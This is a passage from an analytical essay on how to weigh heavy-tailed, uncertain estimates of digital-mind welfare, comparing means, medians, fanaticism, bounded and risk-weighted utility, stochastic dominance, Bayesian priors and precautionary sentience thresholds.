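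Even when projects are independent, a very heavy tail means that many more of them are needed before their average is likely to be close to the mean. If each of 100,000 projects protected a total drawn from the worked example, about 10,000 would involve sentient systems. The combined total would have a mean of 68 trillion human-equivalent years but a median of about 32 trillion, for the same reason that a simulation of 10,000 draws usually underestimates the mean.

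### A certain benefit against an uncertain one

Suppose a funder has to choose between a programme that protects exactly 10 million human-equivalent years and one that protects the whole digital total in the worked example, whatever it turns out to be. The digital programme's mean is 680 million, about 68 times the certain programme's 10 million, but its median is 0, so the certain programme is better by the median. The probability that the digital programme protects more is only 2.9%, because there is a 10% chance that the systems are sentient and, if they are, a 29% chance that their total exceeds 10 million.

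These results correspond to different views of how to measure the loss from a wrong choice. If all wrong choices are equally bad, the funder should choose the certain programme, which is the better one 97% of the time. If the loss is the amount of welfare forgone, choosing the digital programme loses 9.6 million human-equivalent years on average, and choosing the certain one loses about 675 million. The difference between these expected losses equals the difference between the two programmes' mean welfare. This calculation does not show whether a funder should accept this measure of loss when the digital programme is so unlikely to be the better one.

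The digital programme can still have the higher mean after large changes to some assumptions. With the rest of the example unchanged, the probability of sentience would have to fall to about one in 680, or the share of the digital total that the programme protects to 1.5%, for the two means to be equal. A ceiling on the digital total has a stronger effect. If the total cannot exceed about 1.3 billion human-equivalent years, the means are equal even with a 10% chance of sentience and a programme that protects everything.

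Groot Koerkamp and colleagues recommend presenting the value of information alongside an interval, to help readers judge whether more research is worthwhile. If a funder who goes by the mean could learn the digital total before choosing, they would switch to the certain programme whenever that total was below 10 million. This would add 9.6 million human-equivalent years to the expected result. Learning only whether the systems are sentient would add 9 million. Almost all the value of perfect information in this choice therefore comes from learning whether the systems are sentient, even though welfare per subjective year and the number of instances make the mean so uncertain.

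Repeating the choice can also change how risky the digital option is. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always choosing the option with the highest mean once they consider a whole series of decisions. If the funder faced 100 independent versions of this choice, always choosing the digital programme would have at least a 39% chance of protecting more in total. With 1,000 versions, the chance would be at least 75%. But if all the digital programmes depend on the same fact about sentience, the chance is at most 10%, however many times the choice is repeated.

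### Rethink Priorities' medians for animals

Rethink Priorities compared the welfare of animals with that of humans by estimating each species' welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time, relative to the same difference in a human. *Rethink Priorities' Welfare Range Estimates* (Fischer, 2023) gives medians and 90% intervals for 11 farmed species, but not means. For shrimp, the median is 0.031 and the interval runs from 0 to 1.149.

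In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy explains where such numbers come from. The team listed traits that might indicate how intense an animal's experiences can be, and assigned each species a probability of having each trait. Eight models each converted simulated sets of traits into welfare ranges in its own way, for example by adding up the traits or by cubing that sum. Duffy gave the models equal weight and drew 10,000 values from the mixture. A second version added a ninth model based on neuron counts. The table shows some results from the eight-model version.

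| Species | Mean | Median | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.368 | 0.368 | 1.0 |
| Octopuses | 0.38 | 0.271 | 1.4 |
| Shrimp | 0.21 | 0.045 | 4.7 |
| Silkworms | 0.02 | 0.003 | about 7 |

Replacing means with medians makes helping shrimp look 4.7 times less valuable relative to helping chickens. Adding the neuron model widens the gap between the mean and median for shrimp to a factor of 6.6, because it lowers the median to 0.029 but the mean only to 0.19.

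Members of the team defended the medians as a way to account for uncertainty that the models leave out. The mixture covers disagreement among the models, but not the possibility that a model misrepresents the theory behind it or that the whole approach is wrong. One model's strongly right-skewed distribution is partly responsible for the high means. The team expected a fuller treatment to reduce the influence of those means, and described the median as a quick substitute that was neither rigorous nor very principled. Rethink Priorities calls its published figures placeholders.

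Critics replied that the expected welfare range is what matters when comparing ways to help animals, and asked for a specific reason to disregard the high values. Some of them still use the medians, because they think a better model would give means closer to the medians than to the current modelled means. This defence is reasonable, but it treats the median as a rough estimate of a corrected mean, so its merit depends on how large the correction should be.

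The median applies that correction unevenly. Doubts about the whole method affect chickens as well as shrimp, but the median leaves the figure for chickens unchanged and cuts the figure for shrimp by nearly 80%. An analyst could instead model the doubt directly, which would let other people dispute the specific assumptions. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the method is wrong, and that shrimp have a welfare range of 0.02 if it is, gets a mean of about 0.12.

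One critic suggested combining the models with the geometric mean of odds, the average that Bates used for AI risk. The objection to Bates's figure also applies here if the models are competing hypotheses about how welfare works.

The published medians also don't show the chance of zero welfare, because Duffy multiplied each simulated welfare range by a probability of sentience. For shrimp, she used a distribution for crabs that averages 43%. If the simulation had instead drawn a yes or no for sentience, more than half of the draws would have been zero, so the median would have been zero too, and using it would have given shrimp no weight.

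Digital welfare estimates make both problems worse. Choosing medians divides the figure for shrimp by about 5. In the worked example, it divides the total by 6,800 if the systems are sentient, and reduces it to zero once the analyst includes the chance that they are not. An adjustment that large needs its own justification, because general caution about models doesn't imply a particular number.

### What to report

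Reporting five figures lets readers see which conclusions depend on the tail. For the worked example, the analyst could present them in two columns, one of them for sentient systems only, because the 90% chance of zero would otherwise hide those results.

| Figure to report | With a 10% chance of sentience | If the systems are sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, in human-equivalent years | 680 million | 6.8 billion |
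| Median | 0 | 1 million |
| 90% interval | 0 to 1 million | 1,000 to 1 billion |
| Chance that the total is zero | 90% | 0% |
| Share of the mean from the top 1% of outcomes | 99.8% | 97% |

The mean is above the interval in both columns, which looks like an error unless the report explains why. The share of the mean that comes from the top 1% of outcomes explains this, and it also shows that the mean depends on outcomes about which the analyst has little evidence. If the analyst assumes a ceiling, the report should state it and give the mean with and without it.

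Published estimates could easily include the same information. Shiller's abstract gives only a rough headline number and a warning that the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. If his totals were lognormal, the ratios of their means to their medians would imply that the top 1% of outcomes contribute about 69% of the mean for 2030 and 41% for 2050.

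## Whether rare extreme cases should decide

Suppose a funder accepts the whole credence distribution, including its tail. In the earlier choice between protecting 10 million human-equivalent years for certain and protecting the entire digital total, the digital programme would protect an expected 680 million such years but has only a 2.9% chance of doing more good than the certain option. Philosophers disagree about whether such an unlikely advantage should decide the choice.

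### The case for following the mean

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out the standard argument for maximising expected utility, which starts from four conditions on rational preferences between gambles:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
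- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a given chance of A, with C otherwise, is better than the same chance of B, with C otherwise.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse than B.

An agent who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Defenders also argue that anyone who violates one of the conditions can be led to a sure loss through a series of trades called a money pump.

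A funder could satisfy all four conditions and still value the second billion human-equivalent years less than the first. Deciding by the mean of 680 million also requires assuming that utility is proportional to the number of years. That assumption gives utility no upper bound, which conflicts with continuity.

The St Petersburg game shows why. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 years, a 1/4 chance of 4 years, a 1/8 chance of 8 years and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Maximising the mean therefore ranks any chance of playing, however small, above a certain year, but continuity requires some small enough chance to rank below it. Kosonen notes that the four conditions imply bounded utility, so they cannot justify maximising an unbounded total. The lognormal total in the worked example has a finite mean, but replacing it with the log-logistic or log-t curve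 would give the funder something like a St Petersburg game.

Another argument for relying on the mean is that the average result of many independent choices will probably be close to it. This gives little support to taking bets that are extremely unlikely to pay off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes someone who accepts one deal a second for 60 years, each with a 10^−21 chance of creating 10^100 happy lives. After about 1.9 billion deals, the chance that none has paid off is 0.999999999998.

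Wilkinson (2020) replies in *In defense of fanaticism* that very many agents' choices affect how well the world goes, so a shared policy of maximising the mean has far more chances to succeed. As with repeated choices by a single funder, this helps only if the gambles are independent. Zhao accepts that the usual arguments do not support maximising the mean over following risk-averse rules. His own argument, which is about series of decisions, applies only to the extent that the whole series should guide each choice.

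### Fanaticism and the trilemma

Fanaticism, in Wilkinson's sense, is the view that any guaranteed finite benefit is worse than any nonzero chance, however small, of a large enough finite benefit. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also includes the reverse case, in which a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse than any given bad outcome.

Wilkinson's main example involves digital minds. A donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to run on such computers. Even if that chance is one in 10^100, the research has the higher expected value.

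*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that rejecting this kind of conclusion also has drawbacks. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the prize by 10 and the probability by 0.999. But after 50,000 trades, the prize is 10^50,000 years and the chance of receiving it is less than one in 10^21, so the person has given up a certain year and will almost certainly die that night.

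There are three ways to respond:

- **Recklessness:** accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** reject one of the trades, and hold that no increase in the prize could make up for that small fall in probability.
- **Non-transitivity:** hold that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity, which has a large literature of its own. Their case against timidity includes a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A modified raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999, and the next has a 9.9% chance of saving 100,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 998. Each change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives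 and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory must sometimes rank such a raffle no higher than the original, even though each change looks like a clear improvement.

Recklessness has different problems. Two independent St Petersburg games are equally good before either is played, yet a reckless agent would prefer a ticket for the first to whatever finite prize the second pays. With a few plausible assumptions, recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite benefit is better than any certain finite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that is almost sure infinite benefits are impossible, but keeps spending nearly all its resources looking for them when it could build a utopia.

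They also show that moral uncertainty can lead to fanaticism. If a funder maximises expected utility across moral theories, and prefers one option to another whenever every theory they take seriously ranks it higher, their utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one theory's function is unbounded, the sum is too, even if the funder gives that theory very little credence. A funder who divides the budget between moral views, as Tomasik suggests, avoids this result.

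### Wilkinson's further arguments

Wilkinson's first argument resembles the devil's trades, and his second is about scale. Suppose a funder rejects fanaticism and thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of protecting any number of years is no better than protecting 10 million years for certain. The funder might still prefer some such chance to a smaller certain benefit, such as 10 years. If both benefits are then multiplied by a million, the funder no longer prefers the chance, although the probabilities and the ratio between the benefits are the same. Alternatively, the funder might not prefer the chance, however large its benefit, even to one certain year or second. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as anyone likes, such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a tiny benefit at the higher one.

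His last two arguments concern events that nobody can change. Suppose a funder thinks a long shot is no better than a certain benefit, but is very unsure how much welfare there was in the Bronze Age Indus Valley. Adding that uncertain past welfare to both options can make the long shot better, as explained below under stochastic dominance. Wilkinson objects that a choice made today shouldn't depend on beliefs about ancient history. He also points out that research could settle how much welfare there was, and that whatever it found, the funder would go back to thinking the long shot no better. It seems irrational to prefer the long shot while knowing this.

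But fanatics have preferences like this too. A fanatic with a ticket for one of two St Petersburg games knows that, whatever prize they win, they will want to swap it for a ticket to the other game. Kosonen shows that the rule against such preferences, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. If we add Wilkinson's assumption that a known, unaffected background never changes a ranking, the premises also imply that fanaticism is true. The premises of Wilkinson's last argument therefore cannot all be correct, and the argument counts against both sides.

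### Ignoring small probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton proposes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Taken literally, this rule fails for a smooth distribution such as a lognormal, because every exact total has a probability of zero. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more workable version, tail discounting, in which the agent ignores the best and worst outcomes beyond some probability threshold, except to break ties. The table shows the result of applying it to the worked choice.

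| Share set aside at each end | Mean of the digital programme | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.2 million | Certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 million | Digital |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 million | Digital |
| 1 in 1 million | 360 million | Digital |

The ranking changes at a probability of about one in 460, which is far higher than the probabilities discussed in the debate about fanaticism. The far tail makes the digital programme's lead enormous, but the programme would be ahead without it. If the certain programme protected 400 million years instead of 10 million, the ranking would change at about one in 2 million, and the choice would depend on the funder's attitude to the far tail.

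No threshold for ignoring small probabilities has an obvious justification, and with any threshold, probabilities just above it count very differently from those just below. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that someone who excludes a possibility no longer cares how bad it is. A funder who ignores a 0.05% chance of digital suffering would treat a million years of it the same as a trillion years. The verdict can also depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities.

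Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence. Suppose a funder who ignores probabilities below 1% has a 1.5% chance of protecting a billion years. The expected value is 15 million years, so the funder prefers this chance to a certain 10 million years. Now suppose the funder will receive its chosen option only if a coin lands heads. The chance of protecting a billion years falls to 0.75%, which the funder ignores, so it pays a small fee to switch to the 10 million years. If the coin lands heads, the chance is 1.5% again and the funder pays to switch back. The funder has lost money whichever way the coin lands. Kosonen regards such money pumps as a difficult challenge for anyone who discounts small probabilities.

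Kosonen discusses a related problem for groups, called "each-we dilemmas". If 100 funders can each raise a programme's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points, each may ignore their own contribution, even though together they would raise the chance by 5 points.

### Bounded utility

Another way to limit the tail is to place less and less value on each further increase in a very large total. The funder still accepts that such totals are possible, whereas a physical ceiling rules them out.

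Suppose the utility of x human-equivalent years is x / (x + 1 billion). It rises almost in proportion to x at first, reaches one half at a billion years and always stays below 1. The certain programme then has a utility of 0.0099 and the digital programme has an expected utility of 0.0065, so the certain programme is better.

That ranking assumes there is no other welfare in the world. If 9 billion human-equivalent years exist elsewhere whatever the funder does, the digital programme adds more than twice as much expected utility as the certain one. Those years put the world on a flatter part of the curve, where the value of each additional year falls more slowly, so an extra billion years is worth more relative to an extra million. A funder using this function would therefore have to estimate how much welfare exists elsewhere, even in distant galaxies, before choosing.

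Beckstead and Thomas show that bounded utility can also favour long shots. In their example, historians in a utopia are nearly certain that the past was equally good. If they are right, the world is so close to maximum value that helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. It could therefore be better to help only a few people, and only if the history books are false, because extra welfare would matter much more in that unlikely case. Kosonen objects that if welfare adds up across people, a bounded theory can recommend a gamble that is better for nobody and worse for some.

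### Risk aversion for and against digital welfare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the utility of each outcome and transforms the probabilities with a function r. A chance p of gaining x, with nothing otherwise, is worth

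**r(p) × x**

If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of protecting 100 years is worth as much as protecting 25 years for certain. Applied to a whole distribution, the same rule gives extra weight to the worse outcomes and less to the better ones. The digital programme is then worth only about 200,000 human-equivalent years, a fiftieth of the certain programme's value. With a milder function, r(p) = p^1.4, a 50% chance of protecting 100 years is worth 38 years for certain. The digital programme is then worth about 11 million human-equivalent years, and the two programmes are nearly tied.

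Risk weighting doesn't rule out fanaticism. Unless utility is bounded, a large enough x makes the product of r(p) and x arbitrarily large for any positive r(p), however small.

In these figures, the bad outcome is wasted effort. Suppose instead that the digital total consists entirely of suffering, and that the certain programme would prevent 10 million years of some other suffering. The funder can judge each programme by how much suffering it prevents or by how much remains afterwards. Exactly 10 million years of suffering remain if the funder chooses the digital programme, and the whole digital total remains if it chooses the certain one.

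| What the funder measures | Without risk aversion | With r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering that the digital programme prevents | 680 million | 200,000 |
| Digital suffering that remains without the programme | 680 million | 1.4 billion |

Both rows describe the same digital suffering and the same alternative of 10 million years. A funder who wants to avoid achieving nothing chooses the certain programme, because they give most weight to the cases in which the systems aren't sentient. One who wants to avoid a terrible world gives most weight to the cases in which vast numbers of minds suffer, so they favour the digital programme even more strongly than a risk-neutral funder would.

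The first measure tracks the funder's own record, so it is hard to see why someone concerned about the minds themselves should use it. The second gives more weight to the least certain part of the estimate. Beckstead and Thomas also consider timidity especially implausible when the stakes are suffering, since additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad.

### Stochastic dominance with an uncertain background

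One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Almost everyone accepts that the dominant option is better. In isolation, neither programme in the worked choice dominates, because the certain one always protects 10 million years but only the digital one can protect a billion.

Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding expectations* that this can change when people judge options by the total value of the resulting world, because they are very unsure how much value the rest of the world contains. Suppose a funder's uncertainty about that value follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and half of the probability lies within 2 billion human-equivalent years of the median. The certain programme adds 0.16 percentage points to the chance that the world's total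 value exceeds that median, and the digital programme adds 0.22. The digital programme is also at least as likely to exceed any other total, so it dominates.

This gives the funder a reason to choose the digital programme without relying on its mean, but only if the background has heavy enough tails. If the background followed a bell curve, the certain programme would be better at avoiding the lowest totals, and neither programme would dominate. The background also has to be independent of the programme, which it isn't if the rest of the world contains many digital minds, because the same facts about sentience affect both. The argument therefore replaces an assumption about the tail of the programme's value with one about the tail of the background, which is at least as hard to observe.

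Tarsney doesn't think stochastic dominance generally requires people to accept extreme gambles such as Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a little money. Wilkinson reports that Tarsney's result covers many choices with probabilities of at least one in a billion, which would include many that seem fanatical. Tarsney also proposes that no option is rationally better than another unless it stochastically dominates the other. Sempere (2022) calls this absurd in *Infinite Ethics 101* because it leaves so many choices undecided. Sempere prefers to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

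### Whether the estimate is a credence at all

All of these rules start from the probabilities the funder holds, which may differ from a model's output. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, like those in a lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world is. The 10% chance of sentience and the tail of the digital total are credences, so a funder can doubt them without rejecting expected value.

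Holden Karnofsky made this case for charity evaluation in a 2011 GiveWell post, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. He argues that donors should treat an estimate as evidence about a programme's value and combine it with what they already believed about such programmes. The less reliable the estimate, the closer their conclusion should stay to what they believed before.

Suppose the worked example's distribution describes a noisy measurement of the total for sentient systems. The measured value is 1 million human-equivalent years, and sigma is 4.2. Before seeing it, the funder had a lognormal prior with a median of 1,000 and a sigma of 2.1. Bayes' rule combines the two in four steps:

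1. On the log scale, the weight on the measurement is 2.1² / (2.1² + 4.2²) = 0.2.
2. The measurement is three orders of magnitude above the prior median, so the new median is 10^(3 + 0.2 × 3) = 10^3.6, or about 4,000.
3. The new sigma squared is 0.2 × 4.2², or about 3.5.
4. The new mean is 4,000 × exp(3.5 / 2), or about 23,000.

The adjustment reduces the mean from 6.8 billion to about 23,000, a factor of nearly 300,000. Multiplying by the 10% chance of sentience lowers it to 2,300, far below the 10 million for the programme whose benefit is certain.

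The adjustment also reverses the effect of greater uncertainty. Raising the model's sigma from 4.2 to 6 would increase the unadjusted mean from 6.8 billion to about 66 trillion. With the prior, the same change lowers the mean from 23,000 to 15,000, because the funder gives the measurement less weight.

A related problem arises when a funder compares many estimates and picks the highest. Suppose 100 programmes would each protect 1,000 years, and their estimates have independent lognormal errors with a median of 1 and a sigma of 2.1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the 100 will typically be about 176 times too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Digital welfare may be especially prone to it if the cause attracts attention because somebody's estimate was enormous. Adjusting each estimate towards a suitable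 prior corrects the bias, because the highest estimates are the most likely to contain large errors.

One reply is that the adjustment may count the prior twice. If the analyst used everything they knew to choose the 90% intervals for the number of instances, running time and welfare, the resulting distribution already includes the analyst's prior beliefs, and it would be a mistake to combine it with a prior again. The adjustment is appropriate if the inputs came from a more mechanical method, such as extrapolating chip sales or dividing computing power by an estimate of the human brain's.

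Many published estimates mix the two. If the combinations of factor values that contribute most of the mean seem far less likely to the analyst than the model implies, then the model leaves out something the analyst believes, even if each interval was chosen carefully.

The other reply is that the prior is also a guess. The table shows the adjusted mean for four priors, before multiplying by the 10% chance of sentience.

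| Prior median | Prior sigma 2.1 | Prior sigma 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.6 million |
| 100,000 | 920,000 | 26 million |

The highest result is more than 1,000 times the lowest. A charity evaluator can base a prior on the measured results of other charities, but nobody has a record of past digital welfare totals. Using a confident prior with a low median would mean assuming that digital minds matter little, and that assumption needs as much justification as the heavy tail the prior removes.

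### Probability thresholds and precaution

Several writers on AI welfare avoid this dispute by asking whether AI systems deserve any moral consideration, without estimating total welfare. Sebo and Long argue that people should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of sentience, which they define as at least one in 1,000, and that some AI systems will reach that threshold by 2030. Monton uses a threshold to justify ignoring small probabilities, whereas Sebo and Long use theirs to argue that even a fairly small probability is too large to ignore.

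A threshold for consideration doesn't determine how much priority the systems should get. At a 0.1% chance of sentience, the digital programme's mean is 6.8 million human-equivalent years, less than the certain programme's 10 million. Under Sebo and Long's position, a funder could still choose the certain programme, provided it takes the digital minds into account. Using their threshold doesn't avoid multiplying uncertain factors, because they support their forecast by multiplying rough probabilities for proposed requirements for consciousness.

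Jonathan Birch goes further in avoiding numbers. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence supports a realistic possibility that it is sentient. He argues that people then have a duty to consider precautions, which should be proportionate to the risk. He proposes that citizens' panels, informed by experts, judge proportionality by asking whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

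This procedure doesn't multiply a probability of sentience by a population and an intensity, so no unlikely combination of inputs can dominate the result. An AI company could test for signs of distress, or avoid training systems to express it, without deciding whether the expected total is 23,000 or 6.8 billion, because cheap precautions like these may be justified under either figure.

The procedure is less helpful when precautions are expensive or compete for the same budget. A panel judging whether a costly measure is adequate to the risk needs some idea of how many systems could suffer and how badly. If its members rely on their impressions, they may still disagree by many orders of magnitude, and others will find it harder to see where they disagree. Birch's approach also requires a judgement about which possibilities are realistic. That keeps remote speculation out of policy, but a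 possibility judged not quite realistic receives no precautions, however much suffering it would involve.
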